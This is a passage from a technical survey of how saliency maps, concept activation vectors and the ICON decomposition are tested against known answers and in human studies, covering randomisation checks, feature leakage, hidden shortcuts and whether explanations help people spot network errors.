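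Skip connections preserve even more of the original output. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the top of ResNet-34, an image classifier with such connections, the logits for 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original ones. Because the output had changed only partly, a map that changed completely would have misrepresented the network.

These arguments work best when some trained layers are left. Guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed even when none were.

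Binder and colleagues also compared the methods by blurring the 30 highest-scoring regions of each picture and measuring how far the prediction dropped. Across 1,000 ImageNet pictures, guided backpropagation did clearly better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, though it had ranked below all three in the randomisation test. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the output score backward by fixed rules, also did clearly better than those three. Binder and some of his co-authors had helped to invent LRP. The team concedes that blurred pictures are partly implausible inputs. They recommend randomisation only as a pass-or-fail test of whether the weights affect a map at all, not as a way to rank methods that pass.

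### Other architectures and text

Results also differ between networks. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) randomised three networks that locate objects in photographs. They scored how the maps changed on six visual criteria, such as whether a map turned into an edge drawing. Guided backpropagation and integrated gradients both scored 7 for EfficientDet-D0. For Faster R-CNN, an older detector, guided backpropagation scored 1 and integrated gradients 5. The scores are subjective and rest on only 15 images, but the design of EfficientDet-D0 explains guided backpropagation's score on that network. Guided backpropagation differs from the ordinary gradient only at rectifiers, and EfficientDet-D0 has none, so the two methods are identical there.

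The same reasoning applies to any transformer that uses smooth activation functions instead of rectifiers, so the most publicised failure of 2018 cannot recur in these models in its original form.

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) compared the image model Inception with BERT, an early transformer that they trained to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative. They computed integrated gradients with and without the factor x − x′, the difference between input and baseline. On images, the version with this factor kept the outline of the picture as they randomized the weights, while the version without it soon looked like noise. On text, both versions changed right away, and their typical similarity to the original scores was close to zero.

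Kokhlikyan and colleagues give two reasons: the coordinates of a token's vector contain no pattern comparable to the outline of a bird, and summing the scores over those coordinates lets positive and negative values cancel. The criticism that integrated gradients merely redraws the input therefore does not carry over from images to this text classifier. But they averaged over only ten sentences, BERT is very small by current standards, and a change in the scores does not show that the original scores were right. Whether gradient scores are faithful in models that generate text has to be tested on those models.

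### A shift that changes no prediction

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, changed the data and the network together so that the changes cancelled. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 rectifiers on MNIST digits, with black coded as 0 and white as 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that black became −1 and white became 0, and adjusted the constants in the first layer to compensate:

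b₂ = b₁ − w · m

where m is the shift, here −1 for every pixel. All later activations are the same as before, and so is every prediction. Both networks had an accuracy of 98.3 percent. They give the same answers for the same reasons, so a reader would expect them to have the same maps.

The plain gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for the two networks, but gradient times input did not. Suppose the logit is 3x for a single pixel x. After the shift, the compensated network computes 3x + 3:

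| Pixel | Logit in both networks | Gradient × input, black coded as 0 | Gradient × input, black coded as −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| White | 3 | 3 | 0 |

With the original coding, gradient times input gives all the credit to the white pixel. With the shifted coding, it gives the white pixel none and counts the black pixel against the class. The results differ because the method compares the picture with an all-zero image, which is black in the original coding and white in the shifted one.

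Integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline failed in the same way. With a black baseline it gave identical maps, because the baseline shifted with the data. Kindermans and colleagues could break this agreement too, by shifting different pixels by different amounts while keeping the baseline a uniform image. If the user shifted the baseline by the same amounts, the difference x − x′ and the gradients along the path would be unchanged, and the scores would agree again. The test is therefore evidence against carelessly chosen baselines, not against integrating gradients. SmoothGrad passed the test if the method it averaged did, and failed otherwise.

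Other researchers have shown that people can also make gradient maps misleading on purpose.

### A block that carries no information

The plain gradient passes both the randomisation test and the constant-shift test, but Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, found a task in which it is still misleading. Each image in their BlockMNIST dataset consists of two squares stacked in random order. One square contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains a fixed pattern of lines that carries no information about the class.

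Networks trained on these images classified 99.99 percent of new ones correctly, and blanking out the uninformative square changed almost none of their predictions. A correct map should therefore, at least roughly, highlight the digit and leave the other square dark. The gradients of a standard multilayer perceptron and a standard ResNet-18 highlighted both squares.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the maps were highlighting places where the digit appears in other images, an effect they call feature leakage. To check this, they trained new networks on a version of the data in which the digit was always on top. The gradients of these standard networks now highlighted the digit and left the other square mostly dark.

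Shah and colleagues also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified version of the task. An input has d blocks. One of the first d/2 contains a signal, +1 or −1, that gives the class, and the other d/2 never contain a signal. For a very wide network with one hidden layer, some classifier with the largest possible margin has a gradient of equal length in each of the first d/2 blocks and zero in the rest. The gradient shows where a signal could appear, but not where it is in a particular input. The theorem guarantees only that such a classifier exists, so they also trained networks of 10,000 hidden units on inputs with ten coordinates. These networks gave equal weight to all five coordinates that could hold the signal.

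The simplest function that solves this task is

f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

The gradient is 1 in all five coordinates, whichever one holds the signal. This correctly describes sensitivity, because a signal added at any of the five would change the output. It is wrong only if read as showing what in this picture led to this prediction, which is how people usually read a map.

Adversarial training largely removed the problem. In this kind of training, the software alters each training input within a fixed limit so as to mislead the network, and the network learns to answer correctly anyway. Adversarially trained networks highlighted the digit in BlockMNIST and suppressed the other square. Shah and colleagues leave open how this works in general, but their ten-coordinate task suggests a reason. They allowed changes of up to 0.35 in each coordinate. Five such changes can lower the sum above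 from 1 to −0.75, which reverses the answer, so a robust network cannot use the plain sum. It could instead ignore any value between −0.35 and 0.35:

f(x) = Σᵢ [max(0, xᵢ − 0.35) − max(0, −xᵢ − 0.35)], with i from 1 to 5

This function withstands every permitted change. Its gradient is 1 at the signal and 0 at the four empty coordinates, so the map is now specific to the input.

For ordinary pictures, where nobody knows which pixels matter, Shah and colleagues devised a comparison called DiffROAR. They rank the pixels of every picture by the size of their gradients and make two new datasets. One keeps only the top k percent of pixels, and the other keeps only the bottom k percent. They then train a new network on each:

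DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k percent − accuracy with the bottom k percent

A useful ranking gives a positive number, and a random one gives zero on average. For a standard multilayer perceptron, the gradient ranking gave a positive result on photographs of house numbers but was often no better than a random ranking on Fashion MNIST. For standard ResNets on two sets of color photographs, CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the result was negative whenever k was below 40 percent, which means a new network could predict the class better from the pixels with the smallest gradients than from those with the largest. Adversarially trained networks had positive results on all four datasets, and stronger adversarial training made the results more positive.

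DiffROAR measures how useful the kept pixels are to a newly trained network, but the original network may not have relied on those pixels. The shape of the blanked-out area may also reveal the class, for instance by tracing the outline of a bird. BlockMNIST avoids both problems, but its images are far simpler than photographs. Adversarial training produces a different network, so the cleaner maps do not explain the standard network that a user may already have.

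### Planted bugs

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested whether maps reveal the kinds of fault engineers look for. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, they planted four faults and tried more than a dozen methods on each.

One fault was the accidental loss of trained weights. Guided backpropagation and several related methods again produced maps that failed to reflect random weights in the upper layers of VGG-16, an image classifier. Adebayo and colleagues connect this with a proof by Leon Sixt and colleagues about methods that keep mainly positive quantities in the backward pass. Repeated multiplication by matrices of positive numbers turns different starting vectors toward the same direction. For example, if each step turns (a, b) into (2a + b, a + 2b), after three steps (1, 0) becomes (14, 13) and (0, 1) becomes (13, 14). The weights near the output therefore have almost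 no effect on the map, although the weights lower down still shape it. This fits both the failures in the randomisation tests and the successes that Yona and Greenfeld reported.

To test another fault, wrong labels, Adebayo and colleagues flipped the labels of 10 percent of the training pictures in a bird-versus-dog task. For a given picture, they compared the maps from two networks, one trained with the wrong label and one with the right label. The SSIM between the two maps was 0.73 to 0.99 for all methods, where 1 means identical, so the maps gave little sign of which pictures had the wrong label.

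It was also hard to tell from the maps when a network had been trained on the wrong kind of image. For a picture of clothing, the plain gradients of a network trained on clothing and one trained on digits looked alike, with an SSIM of 0.70. But the rank correlation between their pixel scores was 0.001, so the two maps ranked the pixels in unrelated orders of importance.

The maps did reveal one fault, the use of a shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues placed all the training birds in front of a sky and all the dogs in front of a bamboo forest. The resulting network classified backgrounds with no animal in them with 97 percent accuracy, so it had learned the shortcut. The researchers compared each map with two reference maps. One spread the importance evenly over the background, and the other weighted the background by the scores that the same method gave to an empty background. Similarity to the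 weighted reference was between 0.78 and 0.98, while a random map scored almost zero.

The weighted reference is lenient because it comes partly from the method under test. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies across noisy copies of a picture, scored 0.98 against the weighted reference but only 0.075 against the even one. Most other methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against the even reference, so the finding does not depend only on the weighted one. But a bright background shows only where the network is sensitive, not whether it uses the color of the sky, its smoothness or the absence of bamboo. Adebayo and colleagues also knew which region to check, whereas users looking for an unknown shortcut do not.

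## Experiments that test concept vectors against a known answer

TCAV is meant to identify the property that a gradient map leaves open, and researchers have tested it against known answers too.

### Photographs with captions

Kim and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind when they introduced TCAV. They wrote captions into photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and varied how reliable the captions were. At a noise level of 0, every picture of a cab contained the word "cab". At 30 percent, a random word such as "rabbit" replaced three captions in ten, and at 100 percent every caption was random. They trained four networks, each at a different noise level.

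A network trained with reliable captions could learn to use the caption, the photograph or both. To find out which, Kim and colleagues tested the networks on photographs without captions. A drop in accuracy showed that a network had relied on the caption, while a network that remained accurate did not need it. The answer is only approximate, because a network that used both might still do well without captions.

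They then computed an image CAV from each class's photographs and a caption CAV from pictures in which they had shuffled every pixel outside the caption. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the photograph than on the caption, even the network whose training captions were always right. The image concept also had a high TCAV score. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with the noise level, and so did the TCAV score for the image concept.

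Kim and colleagues describe the match as close but do not quantify it. The experiment covered only four networks and three classes, and the researchers knew in advance which two concepts to test, which made the task easier.

They also recruited 50 people through an online marketplace to see whether gradient maps conveyed the same information. Each person judged one network, trained with either 0 or 100 percent noise, in six short tasks. In each task, the person saw four photographs with their maps, made with either integrated gradients or SmoothGrad, and rated how important the image and the caption were to the network.

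People identified the more important concept from the maps 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For cabs, they wrongly thought the caption mattered more to the network trained with perfect captions. They were very confident about equally often whether they were right or wrong. Whenever one kind of map led people to the right concept, the other kind did not.

This is strong evidence against using these maps for this task, but weaker evidence for TCAV. The participants never saw a TCAV score, so the experiment compares people's impressions of four maps with a number computed over a whole class. It did not test whether people would interpret the scores correctly.

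### Disagreement between layers

*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) introduced a synthetic dataset called Elements that allows more detailed tests. Each picture contains four objects, and each object has one of six colors, one of five shapes and one of three textures. Every combination of two or three of these properties is a class, such as "striped squares" or "spotted cyan triangles", so a picture can belong to many classes. A network must distinguish the properties to classify all of them accurately, and the network trained in the paper was 99.98 percent accurate on new pictures.

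A TCAV user has to choose a layer. If the choice did not matter, a step along the CAV in one layer would have the same effect as a step along the CAV in a later layer. Let f be the part of the network between the two layers, and let u and v be the two CAVs. Nicolson and colleagues call the CAVs consistent if

f(a + u) = f(a) + v for every activation vector a

A single rectifier breaks this rule. Let f(a) = max(0, a) and u = 1. Adding u at a = 2 raises f from 2 to 3, which requires v = 1, but adding it at a = −3 leaves f at 0, which requires v = 0.

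Nicolson and colleagues prove that only a narrow family of functions satisfies the rule. Differentiating both sides gives f′(a + u) = f′(a), so the slope of f must repeat with every step of u. Therefore f must be a linear function plus a pattern that repeats along u, and a trained network is unlikely to have that form. In ResNet-50, a classifier trained on ImageNet, Nicolson and colleagues searched for the vector v that best matched a CAV for "striped" in the previous layer, and even the best v left an error. The ordinary CAV for "striped" in the later layer did worse than the best v but better than random directions, so the CAVs in the two layers were related but not equivalent.

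The rule is stricter than TCAV needs, because two CAVs can break it and still give similar scores. Nicolson and colleagues therefore also measured how often the scores themselves disagree. For each pair of a concept and a class, they calculated

agreement = |2q − 1|

where q is the share of layers in which the TCAV score is above the average score of random CAVs. The agreement is 1 if all layers point the same way and 0 if they are evenly split. It averaged 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a selection of ImageNet classes and concepts. But it was 0.5 or lower for 23 percent of the pairs in Elements and 14 percent of those in ImageNet, which means that at least a quarter of the layers contradicted the others.

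The concept "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" in one layer of the Elements network and a negative influence in the next. The linear classifiers recognised shapes with more than 93 percent accuracy in both layers, which gave no reason to trust one layer over the other. In ResNet-50, stripes appeared to matter for tigers and leopards in a late layer but not in earlier ones. A user who tested only one layer would not have noticed either conflict.

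### Entangled concepts

A CAV is named after the concept in its examples, but it may also represent other concepts. Nicolson and colleagues call this entanglement and studied it with three versions of a simpler Elements dataset. In the first, all combinations of color, shape and texture were equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red, though triangles could also have other colors. In the third, all triangles were red and nothing else was.

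They trained a network on each version and compared its CAVs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity in the first network and slight positive similarity in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept.

Even a small similarity between two CAVs can make TCAV scores misleading, because TCAV counts only the sign of each sensitivity. Suppose the logit for "striped triangles" rises along the triangle CAV and does not change in any perpendicular direction. If the cosine similarity between the red and triangle CAVs is 0.2, the sensitivity to red is only a fifth of the sensitivity to triangles. But both sensitivities are positive for every picture, so both concepts get a TCAV score of 1.

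The second network behaved similarly. For the class "striped triangles", "red" scored high along with "striped" and "triangle", although color is not part of the class's definition. Nicolson and colleagues consider the score for red misleading, because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures that contained striped triangles. This result shows that the network does not need red to recognize a striped triangle, but red could still raise the logit. In this dataset a red object is always a triangle, so red is evidence for the class, and its high score may be partly correct.

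Entanglement can also be negative. An object in Elements has only one color, and the CAV for "red" pointed away from those for "blue" and "green". A step toward red is therefore also a step away from blue and green, and the TCAV score cannot separate these effects.

### Concepts tied to a position

In an image network, a layer's activations form grids, so each part of a CAV corresponds to a position in the image. Nicolson and colleagues mapped the CAV's length at each position. The average map was even when the stripes in the concept examples could be anywhere, but when the stripes were always on one side, the CAV was concentrated on that side and close to zero elsewhere. Such a CAV tests whether stripes on that side matter, even if it is labeled only "stripes".

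This can be useful if it is intentional. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network with classes such as "striped triangles on the left". For that class, stripes on the left got a high score, while the score for stripes on the right often did not differ significantly from that of random CAVs. But a user who collects photographs of striped objects may not notice that nearly all the objects are in the center.

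Nicolson and colleagues recommend three checks: computing CAVs in several layers, comparing the CAVs of related concepts to see whether their similarities make sense, and mapping each CAV's length by position. They tried these checks on a ResNet-50 they had trained to recognise melanoma with an AUC of 0.91. The concepts included clinical signs, such as regular or irregular blood vessels, that experts had labelled in another set of images.

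The linear classifiers were only 50 to 65 percent accurate at telling images with a clinical sign from random images. Nicolson and colleagues therefore also compared images showing each sign with images that experts had labelled as lacking it, which raised the accuracy to 60 to 75 percent. The TCAV scores then looked convincing, because many agreed across layers and irregular or atypical signs had high scores for melanoma, as a doctor would expect.

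The CAV for regular blood vessels had a similarity of 0.11 with the CAV for irregular vessels, and zero or negative similarity with the CAVs for every other concept. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the two vessel CAVs were similar because both used the same comparison images. If so, both may largely represent whether vessels are visible instead of whether they are regular. They concluded that they could not meaningfully interpret the scores for the clinical signs, even though the scores matched medical knowledge. Kim and colleagues had relied on a similar match with medical knowledge when they tested TCAV on retina photographs.

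The checks were also inconclusive for a possible shortcut, the ruler that doctors sometimes place beside a lesion. The ruler concept scored higher than random CAVs in one layer and lower in another, although the linear classifiers for the two layers differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point.

### Shortcuts that nobody has named

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which concepts to test. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations would alert users to a shortcut they did not already know about. They used photographs of dogs, X-rays of knees, and X-rays of hands, from which a network estimates bone age. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

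To confirm directly that each network relied on the added signal, they added it to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many predictions switched to the class associated with it. Networks counted as shortcut networks if more than 85 percent of predictions switched, and as normal if fewer than 10 percent switched for each of the three signals. This gives a clearer known answer than the caption experiment did, because it measures how the output changes when the shortcut appears.

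For gradient maps, Adebayo and colleagues made three comparisons with the structural similarity index, where 1 means identical. These are the average results for bone age and the hospital tag, where the correct map highlights only the tag:

| Method | Shortcut network's map and correct map, tag present | Normal network's map and correct map, tag present | Shortcut and normal networks' maps, tag absent |
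|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

The shortcut network's maps highlight the tag when it is present. But the normal network's maps also highlight it considerably, even though the tag hardly affects that network's predictions. A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence of a shortcut. For the blurred background, the maps were unreliable even when the researchers knew what to look for.

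The last column represents a user who has never seen the tag and inspects only ordinary pictures. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give such a user no clear warning. The scores alone don't establish this, because the researchers describe scores between 0.2 and 0.4 as weak similarity, so most maps from the two networks differed. But a user normally has only one network and nothing to compare it with, and even a user with both sets of maps could not tell from a difference which network was faulty.

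Adebayo and colleagues tested the hospital tag, the stripes and the blurred background as concepts. TCAV detected the first two but did not reliably detect the blurred background. It was less prone to false alarms than the maps. To simulate a user who did not know about the shortcut, they tested only other concepts, such as clinical ones for the X-rays, and found no significant difference between the scores of shortcut and normal networks.

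A two-dimensional example shows why testing only the clinical sign can miss a shortcut. Suppose the CAV for the clinical sign is (1, 0) and the CAV for the hospital tag is (0, 1). A normal network has the gradient (1, 0) and a shortcut network has (1, 5). Both have a sensitivity of 1 to the clinical sign. They differ only in their sensitivity to the tag, which is 0 in the normal network and 5 in the shortcut network, and researchers will compute that only if they have already thought of the tag.

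Adebayo and colleagues also tested influence functions, which rank training examples by how much they affected the network's prediction for a given picture. When the picture contained the shortcut, more of a shortcut network's top-ranked examples contained it too, including when the shortcut was the blurred background. But this method also requires the user to choose a picture with the shortcut and recognise what the top-ranked examples have in common.

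They then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model. The participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training examples or only the predictions. Only some had been told about possible shortcuts.

Without this warning, the median rating of a shortcut network was 3 with each type of explanation and 4 with predictions alone. The explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but no group clearly rejected the network. With the warning, the median fell to 2 for TCAV and stayed at 3 for the other explanations. People who had the warning and saw TCAV scores gave the normal network a median of 3, only one point higher than the shortcut network.

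*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task. The obstacle for TCAV is that it tests only the concepts on a list and gives no sign when an important one is missing.

### Dividing a layer's variance among concepts

In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) propose a method that does give such a sign. They argue that many errors of probes and CAVs come from analysing each concept alone. For example, if a network relies on a patient's sex and sex is correlated with income in the test data, income will look important too. In reviewing earlier work, they add that people can distort the scores by tampering with the inputs used to compute CAVs.

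ICON asks how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains when the other concepts are taken into account. Its user needs a few hundred inputs with known values for every concept. The label that the network predicts counts as one more concept. The software puts the activations in a table H and the concept values in a table C, with one row per input, and rescales every column to the same variance. It then looks for weights u and v that

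maximise Cov(Hu, Cv), with u and v of length 1

Partial least squares finds a combination of units and a combination of concepts that vary together as strongly as possible. The software then subtracts what this pair accounts for and finds the next pair, stopping when a new pair contributes less than 1 percent.

Each pair usually involves several concepts, so ICON has to divide the credit among them. The concept with the largest weight goes first and gets all the variance it can explain. The next concept gets only what it adds, and so on. Summing over all pairs and dividing by the layer's total variance gives

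shares of the concepts + share of the label + unexplained share = 1

Suppose sex explains 50 percent of the variance in a combination of units, and income is related to that combination only through its correlation of 0.6 with sex. Income alone would explain 0.6² × 50 = 18 percent. ICON attributes 50 percent to sex and none to income, because income adds no information beyond sex.

The order matters when the network uses both concepts, because sex would also receive credit for the variance it shares with income, and income's share would be too low. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that the data cannot determine how to divide shared variance. They chose a rule that reduces false alarms but makes it easier to miss a weaker shortcut correlated with a stronger one.

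A large unexplained share can mean that the list omits an important concept, or that the layer encodes a listed concept in a way that a linear method cannot capture. ICON does not distinguish between these explanations or identify any missing concept.

### A simulation with 100 concepts

Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on simulated images made of colored shapes. They defined 100 concepts, of which only 15 affected the images. Of the other 85, 60 were correlated with one of those 15. They trained 90 networks and gave each method 500 images and 30 of the concepts. They determined a concept's true importance to each layer by setting its value in the simulator and measuring how much of the layer's variance this accounted for.

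They compared these true shares with each method's scores, rescaled to sum to 1:

error = ½ × Σ |true share − estimated share|

An error of 0 means a perfect match and 1 means complete disagreement. ICON was the most accurate method in the hidden layers but not at the logit:

| Layer | Error of ICON | Lowest error among seven other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last hidden layer | 0.34 | 0.52 |
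| Last hidden layer | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Logit | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Among the methods compared with ICON in the last hidden layer, partial R², a standard measure of how much explained variance is lost when one concept is left out, performed best. Linear probes and both types of CAV had larger errors. As the correlation between an irrelevant concept and a relevant one rose from 0 to 0.6, the probe's score for the irrelevant concept grew by a factor of 8 to 12, while ICON's hardly changed.

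The comparison favors ICON, however, because Rane and colleagues defined true importance as a share of variance, which is what their own method estimates. They note that probe and CAV scores are not shares of variance, so part of the error comes from the difference in scale.

A more basic difference between ICON and TCAV is that ICON measures how much of the variance in the activations a concept explains, while TCAV measures the concept's effect on the output. Suppose a layer has 100 units with equal variance, 99 of which follow the scanner and one the disease, and the logit depends only on the disease unit. The scanner explains 99 percent of the layer's variance but has no effect on the prediction.

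Thirteen of the 15 concepts that affect the images in the simulation are irrelevant to the label. Across the simulated scenarios, these 13 account for 72 to 84 percent of the true importance in the second-to-last hidden layer, 32 to 46 percent in the last hidden layer, and 1 to 2 percent at the logit. A method that perfectly measured each concept's effect on the output would give them almost no importance, and so would have a large error in the hidden layers. The result therefore shows that ICON describes what a layer encodes better than the other methods do, but not that it is better at finding what the network uses.

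Rane and colleagues follow each concept through the layers. If a concept's share is large in early layers and disappears before the logit, the network encodes the concept but probably does not use it.

### An artifact the network never saw

The next test used photographs of skin lesions. Rane and colleagues inserted an artifact that looked like a microscope lens into 0 to 90 percent of the melanoma pictures and trained ten networks. In the network trained with the most artifacts, using the artifact as a shortcut added 7 percentage points to accuracy. At the logits, the artifact accounted for about 0 percent of the variance that ICON could explain in the network trained without artifacts, and 43 percent in the network trained with the most.

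They then examined the clean network, which was trained without the artifact, using sets of test pictures in which the artifact's correlation with melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON gave the artifact less than 1 percent in the last two layers for every set. The linear probe's score rose with the correlation and reached 12 percent of the total for 18 concepts and classes, compared with about 5.6 percent if all had equal shares. The scores of both types of CAV, one from a classifier and one from a difference of means, stayed high and changed erratically.

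In a similar test with a timestamp that none of the networks had seen, ICON's score again stayed below 1 percent. The score from the difference of means was about 9 percent, and the one from the classifier varied between 0.5 and 11 percent.

Rane and colleagues treat the correct score as zero because the network could not have learned to use an artifact it had never seen. But an unfamiliar object can still change a network's output, so this does not guarantee a correct score of zero. Adebayo and colleagues ruled out such an effect for their normal networks by adding the signal and checking the predictions. Still, the clean network was the same for every set of test pictures, so the increase in the probe's score came from the test data and not from greater reliance on the artifact.

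ICON left about 80 percent or more of the variance unexplained in every hidden layer of these networks, and roughly half at the logits. The list of concepts was therefore far from a complete description of what the networks had encoded.

### Two networks trained on brain scans

Rane and colleagues also applied ICON to two networks for which nobody knew the correct explanation. One used brain scans of middle-aged and older adults to distinguish binge drinkers from people who never binge, and was right 60 percent of the time. Of the 30 concepts tested, ICON gave sex the largest share at the logit, and binge drinking explained almost nothing more. A linear probe also ranked sex highly, but gave substantial scores to binge drinking, body mass index and past addiction too.

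To check this, they trained a new network on data in which sex was not correlated with binge drinking. Its accuracy was 53 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. This suggests that most of the first network's modest success depended on the correlation with sex, although the evidence is indirect because it comes from a different network.

The other network estimated people's ages from brain scans, with an average error of 2.9 years. ICON attributed 77 percent of the variance in its predictions to actual age and left 22 percent unexplained by any concept on the list. The probe gave high scores to employment status, sex, reaction time and income. Several of these concepts correlate with age, so a probe can recover them from an age estimate even if the network has learned nothing else about them.

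Rane and colleagues ran two tests on the five concepts other than age that each method ranked highest, eight concepts in total. They first compared the network's error on ordinary data with its error on data in which the concept was no longer correlated with age. This was possible for six concepts, and none showed a significant difference. They then tested whether the network's predictions still depended on each concept after accounting for age and the other seven. The predictions still depended on three: the scan date, reaction time and how often the person drank alcohol. ICON had ranked these three highest after age, although it attributed less than half a percent of the variance to each.

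This evidence counts against linear probes but not directly against CAVs, which Rane and colleagues did not test on the brain scans. The probe ranked employment status highest, but they could run only one of their two checks on that concept. They could not remove its correlation with age because some age groups contained nobody in one of the employment categories. The other check found no significant dependence on employment status.

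## Whether explanations help the people who read them

The full list of a network's weights is a perfectly faithful explanation, but no reader could use it to predict what the network will do. A short explanation is easier to understand but may leave out what matters. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, describe this as a trade-off and expect the most useful explanations to lie between the two extremes. Readers can also misinterpret a correct explanation, for instance by guessing wrongly which property of a highlighted region affected the network's output.

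### Measuring understanding

A person can like an explanation without learning anything from it, so researchers usually set a task. Some ask participants to predict the network's output for new inputs, which measures simulatability. Others ask participants to notice a fault. Adebayo and colleagues, for example, asked people whether they would recommend a classifier that relied on a shortcut. Researchers can also test whether people get better at the network's own task, such as choosing chess moves.

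A participant can predict an accurate network's answers well without understanding the network. If it is right about 95 percent of animal pictures, anyone who recognises the animals can predict its answer 95 percent of the time. For tasks where participants might know the correct answers, Colin and colleagues therefore chose pictures so that the network was wrong about half of them.

An explanation can also give the answer away. Suppose a method simply colored the whole picture red for "wolf" and blue for "husky". Participants who saw these maps during the test could predict every answer and would still know nothing about how the network works. Colin and colleagues therefore showed explanations only while people were learning and hid them during the test. Their measure of usefulness after K training pictures is

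Utility-K = (accuracy of people who learned with explanations) / (accuracy of people who learned without them)

A value of 1 means that the explanations made no difference.

### Where gradient maps helped

Colin and colleagues collected data from 1,150 people through an online marketplace. After screening, about 240 remained in each of three experiments, or roughly 30 for each kind of map. In each of three rounds, participants studied five different pictures with the network's predictions, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. Some participants saw no maps, and a control group saw maps that highlight whatever stands out in a picture, regardless of the network.

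In one experiment, the network told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In another, it distinguished two families of plants by their leaves, a task too hard for most non-experts. The last experiment used an ordinary ImageNet classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. These are the overall usefulness scores:

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
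|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion (covering parts of the picture) | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

For huskies and wolves, people predicted the network's answers significantly better with Grad-CAM, occlusion or SmoothGrad than with no explanation. By the last test, people who had learned with Grad-CAM predicted 84 percent of the answers correctly, compared with 63 percent for people without maps. This result is much more encouraging than that of the caption experiment, in which people who read gradient maps identified the more important concept only 52 percent of the time. But participants in the husky and wolf experiment also saw 15 predictions and could check a guess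 about the snow against them.

The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients gave a small but significant improvement for leaves, while no method helped significantly for foxes. With so few people per method, the experiment could have missed an improvement of two or three percentage points for foxes, but none of the fox scores was above 1.

Colin and colleagues looked for a reason by measuring faithfulness. They deleted the pixels that a map ranked highest and recorded how far the network's score fell. The maps for foxes were no less faithful than the others, and across the experiments the more faithful methods were, if anything, slightly less useful. A good score on this common test is therefore a poor guide to what helps people. This doesn't show that faithfulness is worthless, because the deletion test favors methods that replace missing pixels in the same way as the test.

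They also estimated each map's complexity from how well it compressed. Simpler maps were more useful for huskies and wolves, but complexity did not explain the failure on foxes. The best predictor of usefulness was how similar the highlighted regions looked in the two classes. Snow and grass are easy to tell apart once a map highlights them, but two species of fox have similar ears, and a map does not show which detail of the ear matters. The evidence for this explanation is a correlation across only three tasks, which also differed in other ways.

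### Believing wrong predictions

People who rely on a network's predictions also need to recognise its mistakes. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies, with 50 participants each, using *HIVE*, a framework for testing visual explanations. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. The researchers hid the class names so that participants could not use what they knew about the object.

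Participants who saw Grad-CAM maps for bird photographs accepted 72.4 percent of the correct predictions and 67.2 percent of the wrong ones. For ImageNet photographs, they accepted 70.8 percent of the correct predictions and 55.2 percent of the wrong ones. Three other methods, which build the explanation into the network, gave similar results. People accepted more than half of the wrong predictions in every study of this kind.

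In another task, participants saw four possible answers for one picture, each with its own map, and chose the one they thought was correct. For birds, participants using Grad-CAM chose the right answer 71.2 percent of the time when the network had classified the picture correctly, but only 26.4 percent of the time when it was wrong, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. When Kim, Meister and colleagues instead asked which answer the network had chosen, participants identified 53.6 percent of its wrong answers. The maps therefore gave participants some information about the network's choice but not about whether it was right, and a faithful map can make a network's mistake look reasonable.

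Kim, Meister and colleagues attribute the high acceptance of wrong predictions to confirmation bias. However, they compared participants' results with chance rather than with those of people who saw no explanations, reasoning that without class names or explanations, people would have nothing to judge by. The studies therefore show that explanations did not protect people from wrong predictions, but they do not measure how much the explanations increased people's trust.

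Participants still valued having explanations. On average, they said they would prefer a network without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones.

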